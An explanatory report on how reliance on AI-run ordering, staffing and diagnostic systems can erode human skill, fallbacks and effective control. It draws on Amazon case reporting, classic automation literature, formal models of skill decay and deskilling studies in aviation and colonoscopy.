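# Human dependence on AI-run logistics, science and resource systems, and the loss of human agency

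## What does it mean to depend on a system that AI runs?

Businesses, laboratories and utilities leave a growing share of their daily decisions to artificial intelligence (AI). Software forecasts demand and orders stock, plans delivery routes, chooses the next experiment and matches electricity supply to use. In an AI-run system, AI makes and carries out most of the operating decisions, and people set the goals or handle exceptions. Such systems can be cheaper and faster than the planning offices they replace, but the people responsible for them may gradually lose the skill, information or alternatives they would need to redirect or stop them.

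In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use "enfeeblement" to mean people coming to depend on AI for mental work they used to do themselves. Gradual disempowerment is the broader hypothesis that humanity could lose influence step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. Both ideas build on a more ordinary kind of dependence, which is easiest to see in a business that buys and moves goods.

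### One order at Amazon

At Amazon, vendor managers once dealt with brands and decided how many units of each product to stock. A team led by the machine-learning researcher Ralf Herbrich set out to provide them with demand forecasts. Textbook methods worked for perhaps a thousand products, but Amazon had 20 million, so the team kept trying new formulas. It ran each one on the previous year and compared the result with what staff had ordered. Once the forecasts were good enough, Amazon put them into the managers' ordering tools, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*. The project took the name Hands off the Wheel in 2015.

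Suppose a brand tells its manager at Amazon about a big advertising campaign next month. The algorithm has no record of the campaign and orders the usual amount. In the early days, the manager could simply raise the order. Later, Amazon wanted anyone who overrode the software to justify it, and managers grew reluctant to try, former and current employees told Bloomberg in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018). Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager there from 2014 to 2016, thought the software did the job better than managers did. Amazon has since published an account saying that the purpose of the automation was to free staff to build new products, rather than to cut jobs.

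A similar dispute arose in Amazon's warehouses in 2026. The company has been testing a tool called Full Facility Load Balancing, which rechecks staffing every few minutes and flags workers to move to wherever packages are piling up. Amazon internally projected that the tool would save nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year. Managers kept overriding or avoiding it. Some complained that it recommended staffing cuts after a brief lull or pulled people away from urgent areas. One asked whether it accounted for the fact that a tall, heavy colleague was better at certain work than a small 67-year-old. Amazon wrote in a planning document that its goal for 2026 was "hard enforcement", according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), which cites reporting by Business Insider.

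Amazon rejects that account. The company told Business Insider that it was running a pilot at a few US sites, that the quotations came from an early planning document, and that managers still make the final staffing decision. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), reports this reply at length and adds that Amazon's documents describe some sites that had too many staff and altered time records to hide the hours. Managers who can override the software can correct its mistakes, but they can also use that power to continue bad practices.

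### From advice to exceptions

Handing work to AI usually goes in steps, and the useful thing to watch at each step is what happens when nobody does anything.

When the software only advises, it produces a forecast and a person places the order. If that person is off sick, no order goes out. When the software needs approval, it draws up the whole order, including the quantity and supplier, and a person has to sign it. The order still doesn't go out if nobody acts, but the person now checks the order instead of writing it. In the last step, people handle only exceptions. The software sends the order even if nobody acts, and a person looks only at cases that the software flags or that someone complains about.

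A person who spent one minute on each of 20 million products would need about 41,700 eight-hour days to review them all once. At that scale, requiring human approval either slows the business severely or leads people to approve orders without thought. This pushes organisations towards having people review only the exceptions, which is often sensible. But the software's rules then determine most of what people see. If an advertising campaign is missing from the data, the week looks ordinary and the software raises no flag, so a manager who knows about the campaign has to go looking for the affected order.

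A firm can be at different steps for different decisions. While vendor managers at Amazon could still override stock orders, the company had already moved the negotiation of "lightning deals" (short sales of popular goods) to a portal. A handbag maker logged in, and the software determined whether Amazon wanted the deal and how many units it would take, with no manager to argue with. Warehouses in general are still well short of being run by AI, though it could soon handle a substantial share of their decisions. *AI could make a quarter of warehouse decisions autonomously by 2028* (Peachey, 2026) reports that most organisations expect AI to make or carry out more than 25% of the day-to-day decisions in their warehouses without a person by that year.

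### The right to say no, and the power to

Formal authority is the legal or nominal right to give a system instructions or switch it off. Effective control is the practical ability to use that right in time and without unacceptable difficulty or harm. The vendor manager with news of a campaign kept formal authority throughout but had less effective control, because overriding the software meant filling in a form and explaining why to a boss, and the manager knew the software was usually right. Managers also have an incentive to defer to the software, since a wrong override is their own mistake, whereas many other managers also go along with bad orders.

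People can keep full authority over a system and still lose all control of it. Suppose a retailer has ten days of stock on its shelves, and its last human buyers left years ago. It would need three weeks to assemble people who could order by hand. The managing director may switch off the ordering software at any time, and nobody has disobeyed the director or hidden the switch, but switching it off today would mean eleven days of empty shelves. So the software stays on, even if its orders are poor, as long as poor orders do less harm than none.

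That retailer is dependent, meaning that withdrawing the system would do serious harm because no adequate substitute is ready. It lacks a fallback, which is the set of people, tools and procedures that take over when the AI is withdrawn or fails. If the retailer had a few practised buyers and a working set of supplier contacts, the director could use the same software and still have a real choice about whether to keep it.

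Human agency is the broader ability of people, alone or together, to choose what a system is for and to change what it does. If Amazon did enforce its staffing software, a site manager would lose control, but much of it would pass to the executives and engineers who set the software's rules. Shifting control from some people to others may be unfair to the manager, or unwise, but it isn't a loss of human agency in this broader sense. It would become one if head office also found that it couldn't run the warehouses any other way.

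### Doing, judging, choosing

People who worry about dependence often say that humans will "lose the ability" to run things. That phrase covers at least three abilities, which humans can lose separately.

One thing people can lose is the ability to do the work themselves, such as forecasting demand for garden furniture and placing the order. This ability fades when people stop practising, as researchers have measured in several professions. Its loss is the most visible but, on its own, perhaps the least serious, since plenty of people run restaurants without being able to cook.

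People can judge the work without being able to do it. The manager who knew about the advertising campaign could see that an order was too small without being able to compute a forecast. But judging takes some knowledge of the trade and something to compare with, and automation can remove the comparison. Herbrich's team tested its formulas against a year of orders placed by people. Once software places nearly all the orders, last year's record is mostly the software's own and can't be used for that test. Amazon's planners wrote that without enforcement they could not truly measure the algorithm's accuracy. They had a point, since constant overrides hide what the recommendations would have achieved, but full enforcement leaves no record of how the managers would have done. To find out which is better, a company has to enforce the recommendations in some cases and let managers override them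 in others.

Another ability is choosing the system's goals. In stock control, a single number can set the goal. If a missed sale costs a shop $6 and an unsold unit costs $2, the textbook rule is to hold enough stock to cover demand in 6/(6+2), or 75%, of selling periods. If a missed sale costs $18 instead, the figure rises to 90%. Whoever sets that cost decides how much empty shelves matter, which is a commercial question for toys but also a medical one for insulin. A buyer might be able to do every calculation and spot every bad order, yet have no say over that number. A board might keep the formal right to set it without any of its members knowing the number exists.

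### When handing over the work is harmless

None of this makes delegation suspect in itself. An airline passenger can't fly the plane, can't tell a good instrument approach from a poor one, and can't get off until it lands. But the passenger chose the destination and can take the train next time. Other pilots can judge the approach, and there are enough pilots that no traveller depends on any one of them.

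A power company is a harder case, because a household depends on it for decades and people may die if they lose power in winter. Most of what preserves agency here is outside the household. Regulators can order changes, a city can bring in another operator, and engineers who understand the grid work for many employers. Customers have little control individually but a good deal when they act together through a government.

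Dependence and loss of agency are separate things. The test of whether one is turning into the other is whether people could, in practice, take the work back or give it to someone else before doing so became more harmful than carrying on. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue similarly about the most extreme case, the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Delegation alone does not amount to it, they argue, since people may keep effective decision rights, options for replacement and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The danger lies in whatever might stop these safeguards from working.

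To show that a task delegated to AI can be taken back, somebody has to be able to name who would take over, what tools they would use and how long they would need, and it helps a great deal if they have tried it. A contract clause or a shutdown button isn't enough. Whether the task can be taken back can also change while the system stays the same. A retailer that can return to human buyers this year may not be able to in ten years, if its buyers retire and its competitors have none to hire away. Switching to a rival's software would then change the supplier, but AI would still do the buying.

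### Butler, Forster and Wiener

The idea is much older than AI. In the satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), the English writer Samuel Butler has a traveller translate a treatise called "The Book of the Machines", from a country that has turned against machinery. Its fictional author fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any machine that already exists, and wants that movement "checked while we can still check it". He argues that if people lost every machine, down to the last knife and rag of clothing, and the knowledge to make more, they would be extinct in six weeks. He concludes that it is too late to destroy all machines, and that people should destroy as many as they can do without.

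The argument goes too far. People have long needed clothes and knives without being controlled by them. The thought experiment also removes not only the machines but the knowledge people could fall back on.

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in single rooms, and a worldwide Machine brings them air, food and conversation. They need respirators to visit the surface. When the authorities abolish respirators, hardly anyone apart from a few lecturers objects, because hardly anyone wants to go. People worship the Machine, though it is still officially humanity's "implement". Each person knows his own duties, but nobody understands the whole system. When the music develops a fault, the heroine, Vashti, threatens to go to the Central Committee. She learns that complaints reach it only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, the body she is complaining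 to. Listeners eventually get used to the fault. Then the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. When everything finally stops, people in the tunnels scream for respirators.

Forster's story is a fable and isn't evidence about real institutions, but it gets the order of events right for this kind of loss. People remove the fallback first, while everything still works, and for reasons that sound sensible. Near the end, Forster compares the Machine to a garment, harmless as long as man "could shed it at will", which is close to the reversibility test.

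The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he disputed the common belief that people can always intervene in a machine they have made. His main reason was speed, which can put a machine beyond people's control even if it is no cleverer than they are. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work perfectly. Similarly, people may understand what a fast machine is doing only after it has finished, when even sound criticism is too late to matter. Wiener warned that if people can't intervene once the machine has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

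Wiener also saw that the power to stop a machine is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to stop it. He compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which patients may have sound muscles but can't stand up because they no longer sense their body's position. In his business example, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the line at any time, and would have known when to do so from a weekly count of unsold bottles.

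## Why can a more reliable machine leave people less able to take over?

The owner of Wiener's bottle factory lacked only the information to know when to stop the line. But someone with that information, the switch and plenty of warning can still make things worse by taking over, because running a plant by hand is a skill that fades without use. The more reliable the machine, the longer it tends to be since anyone last used that skill.

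### The work that automation leaves behind

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, plus the job of taking over when something goes wrong.

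An experienced operator can bring a furnace smoothly to a new temperature with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After years of watching an automatic controller, the experienced operator may handle the furnace like a novice, and may not be able to tell whether the swinging readings come from a fault or from their own clumsy corrections. People also usually have to take over when the process is already going wrong, which requires more skill than ordinary manual work.

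Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching can't replace this. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone called to an emergency has to act without that preparation.

Watching the machine does little to keep people in practice. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making them write a log doesn't solve this, since they can copy down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Operators are also supposed to judge whether the computer is doing its job properly, even though it was installed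 because it does that job better than they do.

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills that later operators would lack. If that is right, a smooth first decade after automation is weak evidence that the third will also go smoothly.

Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impossible. Simulators help less with faults that nobody has thought of. Frequent alarms give operators practice on the job, so a plant that hardly ever needs them to step in has to pay for all their practice separately. Bainbridge wrote that perhaps "the final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

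The same problem may not fully carry over from controlling a furnace to office work. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers on how people work with automation. They found the familiar pattern in which people come to rely on a system, lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity and struggle to respond when it fails. But most of that research concerns people controlling complex machinery, often in emergencies, and the review leaves open how far the findings apply to business processes.

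### Why a better checker leaves less skill

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), by an economist and an AI safety researcher, uses a model to show that even careful managers can let their staff lose skill. In its main example, an organisation foresees this decline and bears the full loss from every error its staff miss, but still lets most of the skill go.

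Staff in the model look for a particular kind of error, such as a flaw in a software update, with help from an automated checker that sometimes goes down. During an outage, they rely on their verification capacity, meaning their ability to detect that error without the checker. This capacity fades by 15% per period, and the organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for.

Evidence from different sources adds up. In the example, the share of errors that staff detect is

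Φ(√(0.25 + skill + checker) − 1.645)

where Φ is the function that turns a score on the bell curve into a probability. The 0.25 is what people without special training can pick up. The 1.645 comes from allowing false alarms on 5% of sound items. The checker's contribution is 2.25 if it is weak, 16 if it is strong and zero if it is down.

If the organisation raises its staff's skill from 2 to 3, detection rises from 44% to 56% with no checker running, from 68% to 76% with the weak checker, and from 99.57% to 99.70% with the strong one, which leaves almost nothing for staff to catch. The extra skill costs the same in every case, but the strong checker removes nearly all of its everyday benefit. The skill is then useful mainly in an outage, and only 3% of working periods lead into one.

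Gan and Gan let each organisation choose the cheapest mix of practice and training, then cut off the checker after it had worked for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill kept | Errors detected, checker working | Errors detected, start of outage | Errors detected, ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middling | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
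| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People with no special training would detect 12.6% of the errors, so the staff with the strong checker start the outage not much better than beginners. The harm comes mostly at the beginning, because the organisation starts rebuilding at once and the staff recover most of what they lost within ten periods.

Gan and Gan chose these parameters for illustration, so the 21.5% isn't a forecast for any real workplace. The direction of the effect is more general. In a two-period version of the model, they prove that a better checker never raises the amount of skill an organisation chooses to build, as long as better checking makes extra skill less valuable. That condition can fail when the organisation tolerates a false-alarm rate of less than about 2.3% and the checker would catch fewer than half the errors without skilled staff. It can also fail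 outside the model, because some tools make an expert's interpretation more valuable. Studies have found weaker unaided performance among airline pilots and doctors performing colonoscopies when they routinely used automation, but Gan and Gan acknowledge that none of these studies isolates this mechanism.

### A reserve has to outlast the delay

An organisation might answer that it will retrain people if the checker ever fails. Whether that works depends on how long the training takes.

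Suppose an outage begins today, and training that starts today first helps L periods from now. Until then the organisation has only the skill it already holds, and a fraction q of that survives each period. A stock S shrinks to S × q after one period and S × q² after two. The last decision before help arrives comes L − 1 periods into the outage, when the stock is down to S × q^(L−1). If the job needs skill K throughout, then S × q^(L−1) must be at least K, which gives the reserve rule:

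S ≥ K / q^(L−1)

In Gan and Gan's example, the job requires a skill level of 1, staff keep 90% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. Staff who start at 1 are skilled enough for the first decision, but then fall to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. To be skilled enough for all four decisions, they have to start at 1/0.729, or about 1.372. They would have to start at 1.11 if training took two periods, and at 3.19 if it took twelve.

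So an organisation can keep more skill or shorten the wait for help, and a standing contract with outside experts may be cheaper than constant practice for its own staff. It needs a smaller reserve if trainees are already due to qualify during the outage, or if manual work maintains people's skills while the checker is down. But a retailer has no reserve if it would run out of stock before it could assemble human buyers, however good its retraining plan is.

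### The cheapest plan and the guaranteed minimum

The strong checker may still be worth buying. Gan and Gan calculated the combined cost per period of errors, practice and training, with every organisation starting at the same level of skill. The cost is 1.835 with the weak checker, 1.203 with the middling one and 0.701 with the strong one. Over a long run of working periods and outages, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% with the weak one, but during outages it misses more, 41.3% against 23.0%.

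An organisation should minimise its average loss and accept bad outages if errors are independent and each does modest harm, but not if a burst of missed errors could poison a water supply. Minimising the average loss means weighting the harm in an outage by the probability of an outage, so the rarer outages are, the less an organisation gains by preparing for them. A guaranteed minimum applies in every outage, however rare. An organisation that counts every loss honestly can therefore still fall short of such a minimum if nobody requires it to meet one.

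Meeting a minimum skill requirement may not cost much. Suppose a rule requires organisations to keep enough skill to detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. Those using the weak or middling checker would have no extra costs because they already keep enough skill. With the strong checker, the rule would add 0.106 per period, or about 15%, bringing the total to 0.807, still less than half the cost of using the weak checker. In this model, the best response is to buy the better checker and spend part of the savings on keeping people in practice.

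A minimum also doesn't require estimating how often outages will happen, which an organisation can seldom learn from its own history. It still protects people if errors are more common during outages, as they would be if one botched update introduced errors and broke the checker. But someone outside the organisation may have to impose it. With the middling checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps so little skill that it detects 23% of errors when an outage starts, instead of 50%.

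Besides maintaining human skill, an organisation can protect itself by keeping a second checker, postponing decisions or tolerating more false alarms. If the staff who relied on the strong checker accept false alarms on 20% of sound items instead of 5%, they detect 50.6% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 21.5%. They need no extra skill to do this, but the additional false alarms create more work.

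### When people delegate because the machine is better

The organisation in that model plans ahead. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, leave out the planner and model people who hand over more work when AI does it better than they do. Their model has two quantities that change over time. H is human skill, from 0 to 1, where 1 is full mastery, and D is the share of work that people delegate. A is the ability of the AI on the same scale as H (Park and colleagues write it as K). When everyone behaves alike, the equations are:

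dH/dt = a(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

dD/dt = c(A − H)D(1 − D) + sD²(1 − D)

The left-hand sides are rates of change. In the first equation, people learn at rate a, but only from the share of work they still do, and they learn more if they already have some skill. They forget at rate b as they delegate. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning again. In the second equation, delegation grows when the AI is better than people and shrinks when it is worse, at a speed set by c. Social pressure, s, adds to delegation as more people delegate.

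Two states can sustain themselves. In the independent state, people have full skill and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0). In the dependent state, they have no skill and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1).

To see whether the independent state is stable, suppose people start delegating a tiny share of their work. H is still almost 1 and D² is negligible, so the second equation reduces to about c(A − 1)D. If the AI is worse than a fully skilled person, A − 1 is negative and delegation dies away. If the AI is better, delegation grows. Even when the two are equal, social pressure pushes delegation up. So the independent state stops being stable once AI matches people at their best. Faster learning or slower forgetting can't restore stability, so someone would have to hold delegation down from outside.

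The dependent state, by contrast, is stable however good or bad the AI is. Even poor AI does better than people with no skill, so any work people take back soon returns to the AI. When A is below 1, there is a tipping point between the two states, and which side of it a population starts on determines the state it ends up in.

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people whose skill and delegation varied at random, and found a tipping point well before AI equalled human mastery. Average skill stayed above 0.8 when the AI's ability was below 0.80, but ended at 0.594 for an AI ability of 0.85, 0.162 for 0.90 and 0.045 for 0.95. Skill fell most steeply near an AI ability of 0.85, which they treat as a critical threshold. With other settings, the threshold was between about 0.82 and 0.92.

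The 0.85 threshold describes one simulated population and depends heavily on how the simulation began. The simulated people started with an average skill of 0.8, so an AI of 0.85 outperformed them from the first day. When Park and colleagues ran the equations from a skill of 0.95 with 2% of work delegated, skill stayed near its maximum well past 0.85. The loss of stability at 1, by contrast, follows from the equations themselves.

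### What a cap on delegation would preserve

Suppose a rule stops people from delegating more than a share d of their work, and they always delegate as much as it allows. Skill settles where learning and forgetting balance. Leaving out the small ε, the first equation then gives

aH(1 − H)(1 − d) = bHd

Dividing both sides by H and rearranging gives

H = 1 − (b/a) × d/(1 − d)

If people forget at a tenth of the rate at which they learn, b/a is 0.1. Delegating half the work then leaves skill at 0.9 of its full level, delegating 80% leaves it at 0.6, and delegating 90% leaves it at 0.1. Going from 80% to 90% therefore reduces skill five times as much as delegating the first half of the work. Above about 91%, skill falls to zero.

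This is a reason to be careful about delegating the last few tasks people still do themselves, even though they may look the least worth protecting. But the right cap on delegation depends on b/a, the ratio of the forgetting rate to the learning rate, which differs from skill to skill. Park and colleagues list baseline rates of 0.03 for forgetting and 0.05 for learning, a ratio of 0.6. At those rates, delegating half the work leaves skill at 0.4, and delegating more than 62.5% leaves none. Anyone setting a practice floor, a required minimum of unaided work, needs to know the ratio for that skill.

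In Park and colleagues' simulation, with the AI set at 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks unaided raised their final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. That preserves 92% more capability, as they report, but is still less than a third of full skill. Requiring 40% raised it to 0.528. Unreliable AI had a similar effect. Skill ended at 0.127 with AI that never failed, but at 0.346 with AI that was unavailable a quarter of the time, because each failure forced people to practise.

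### How well the second model holds up

The equations are simple, but the data behind them are thin. Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates from published findings on students, doctors, users of satellite navigation and pilots. In the student case, an exam score 17% lower after four sessions with AI gave a rate of −ln(0.83)/4, or 0.047 per session. Because this calculation fits one unknown to one data point, it would have matched a drop of 5% or 50% just as perfectly. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and point instead to the same equations working across very different skills, but equations that can match any single drop are bound to fit each of those skills too.

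The paper had more data for schools. It fitted the first equation to 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. With three shared parameters, the model accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores.

The fit is less impressive than it sounds. More delegation can only lower skill in this equation, so it can't explain why Finland started well above Indonesia despite having far more internet use. The model has to take each country's starting level from the data, and much of the fit may come from those levels. Park and colleagues favour their model partly because a rival needs 16 parameters, but counting the 15 starting levels would bring theirs to 18.

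The fit also doesn't show what caused the scores to fall. Nearly all the data predate the wide use of AI chatbots, and much else changed in schools as the internet spread. Park and colleagues name the pandemic, curriculum reforms and demographic shifts as possible causes, and accept that their analysis can't establish causation. The cause of the newest PISA results is similarly unclear. Scores stagnated or fell again in many countries, according to Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026). This federation of teachers' unions blames excessive use of AI, along with shorter attention spans and a shortage of teachers.

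The claim that dependence is practically irreversible is weaker still. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. In their supplement, they estimate that going from zero skill to half would take about 2,000 time steps with all AI removed. That figure assumes people keep learning as slowly as they do at first, but in the equation they learn faster as their skill returns. Solving the equation gives about 92 steps. Losing half their skill under full delegation takes about 23, so relearning is about four times slower than forgetting. That could be disastrous in an emergency, but the loss isn't permanent. In this model, people stay dependent mainly because a better AI is still available.

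Another objection is that people can use the time they save to get good at something else. Park and colleagues tested this with a version that has two skills. When AI was strong at only one and people put all the freed time into the other, their total skill rose slightly. When AI was strong at both, both skills collapsed. The first result is consistent with what happened with calculators, which outperform everyone at arithmetic but have left people plenty of other mathematics to learn.

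Park and colleagues themselves call the threshold a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would need to spend years following people who use AI of different strengths, then take the AI away and see how fast they recover.

### Who pays for skill that can leave?

Both models assume that a worker's skill stays with the firm, but workers change jobs. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) treats a worker's ability to step in as an investment by the firm. The firm decides how much work to give a worker who is less productive than its AI. Giving the worker more lowers output today but builds skill for when the AI fails.

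In their model, the share of work that has to go through the worker just to keep skill from declining is g/(fp + g), where p is the probability that the AI fails, g is the rate at which skill erodes and f is the rate at which the worker learns. With g = 0.3 and f = 0.5, values that Singh and colleagues use in one illustration, the share is 57% when the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% when it fails 10% of the time and 98% when it fails 1% of the time. A very reliable AI's failures give the worker so little practice that the firm has to provide almost all of it deliberately. Yet the firm has less reason to pay for that practice, because it will seldom need the skill. These figures assume that workers learn from seeing the AI succeed as well as from covering for it.

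If workers can't leave, the firm gives the most practice to its least skilled people. They have the most to gain, and the firm can bring them up to a useful standard without paying high wages. It has no reason to train anyone beyond that standard. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm cuts back on practice.

Workers' ability to change employers can reverse this. If all firms pay the same wage for the same skill, they can't outbid one another, so workers prefer the employer that will teach them more, and firms can recruit by offering practice. Firms gain most from offering it to skilled workers who are just short of the AI's level, so the people whose skills a single firm would have let decline may now get the most practice.

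But the firm also loses some of the skill it pays for when workers leave. If workers care little about what a job will teach them, firms in the model invest no more in skill than they would if nobody could leave, and usually less. In one numerical example, one of two identical firms keeps its workers fully involved, while the other leaves everything to the AI and later draws on the same pool of workers. The second firm earns more, 7.73 per worker against 7.47.

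Singh and colleagues offer theory rather than data, and real firms can keep staff with bonuses and contracts. Still, the example shows why a firm's plan to hire help in an emergency may work only if few other firms plan to do the same.

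## What do studies show about human skill once AI does the work?

The models of skill loss assume that people get worse at work they stop doing. To measure how much worse, researchers have to take the machine away and test them. They have done this with pilots, doctors, programmers and students. How to interpret the results depends partly on whether those people ever had the skill.

### Losing a skill and never forming it

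Suppose a hospital's AI breaks down. An older doctor examined thousands of patients unaided before the AI arrived but is now out of practice. A younger doctor trained with AI from the first day. Both may miss the same growth, but only the older doctor has gone through deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, because the younger one never formed the ability.

The older doctor can probably tell that the work has got worse, and has an earlier level of skill to recover. The younger doctor never reached that level, and so has no earlier standard to compare with and needs full training rather than a refresher. The hospital may also discover the two problems at different times, because lost skill shows up in its existing staff, while skills the younger doctors never learned can stay hidden until the older ones retire.

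*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes between the skills workers already have and the formation of new ones. To measure the loss of existing skills, researchers can test the same people before and after they start using AI. Learners have no earlier skill level to serve as a baseline, so researchers have to compare those who use AI with similar learners who don't.

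To measure whether people have lost skill, a study has to test them with the AI off. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes studies in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion. That is a serious problem, but the doctors may have trusted the AI too much rather than lost any skill.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

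Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still fly well by hand, even though they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

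This fits earlier research, cited by Gan and Gan, which found that unused mental skills fade faster than physical ones. That is a concern for the systems in this report, because ordering stock and balancing a power grid are nearly all mental work.

In *Flying the needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a precision approach by hand, following instruments down towards the runway. Recent practice was a better predictor of their performance than total flying experience or the time since flight school. Long experience apparently doesn't keep pilots from losing skill once they stop flying by hand.

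The two results are compatible, because pilots can keep the ability to fly by hand and still become less precise. But Haslbeck and Hoermann selected pilots at random and did not assign how much each one practised, so some of the pattern may arise because pilots who are good at flying by hand do it more often. Neither study tested the same pilots repeatedly over the years.

Even in aviation, there are no good records of how often pilots practice flying by hand. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more, citing a rise in handling errors. According to Gan and Gan, government auditors found three years later that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

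### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

The best-known study of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates go with better cancer prevention.

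Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so doctors who had become used to it still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

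In the three months before they began using AI, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

However, the centres also became busier. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier, more tired doctors might have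 found fewer growths.

Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which is the obvious thing to check. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, regards this as an important omission in a critical summary titled *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Zhou also suspects that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that the adjustment didn't capture.

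Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with AI, which is more than they found unaided in the same months but less than the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced. Detection could have fallen, with or without AI, because doctors had a heavier workload, saw a different mix of patients or had stopped looking as hard. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% is also small enough to be chance.

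Across 20 randomised trials, detection was about 8 percentage points higher when doctors used AI than when they worked unaided. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors worse at unaided examinations, as it may have in the Polish clinics, some of that difference could come from lost skill rather than from AI's help.

The fall was largest at the centres that had started highest. One of them began at 39.7% and dropped by 12.1 points. Some of that may be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination to 0.063. But they are rare, so a study of this size could easily miss a real decline.

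### Lost skill or changed habits?

Osmani also doubted that doctors with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. They might instead have changed their habits. This doubt is more reasonable given the pilots who could still fly by hand after little practice, although spotting a growth is a different kind of task.

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that "skill reallocation" was taking place. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may put less effort into watching every frame and more into exposing the whole bowel wall. That could be a sensible use of their attention while the AI is on. When it is off, the patient is worse off whether the doctor has shifted effort or lost skill, but a doctor can presumably change a habit faster than rebuild a lost skill. In reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors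 described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

A Norwegian trial has since tested how doctors perform after AI is taken away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors at three clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require waiting for a laboratory report.

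| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. The apparent improvement from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctors did the examinations, because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did few of them in the last phase.

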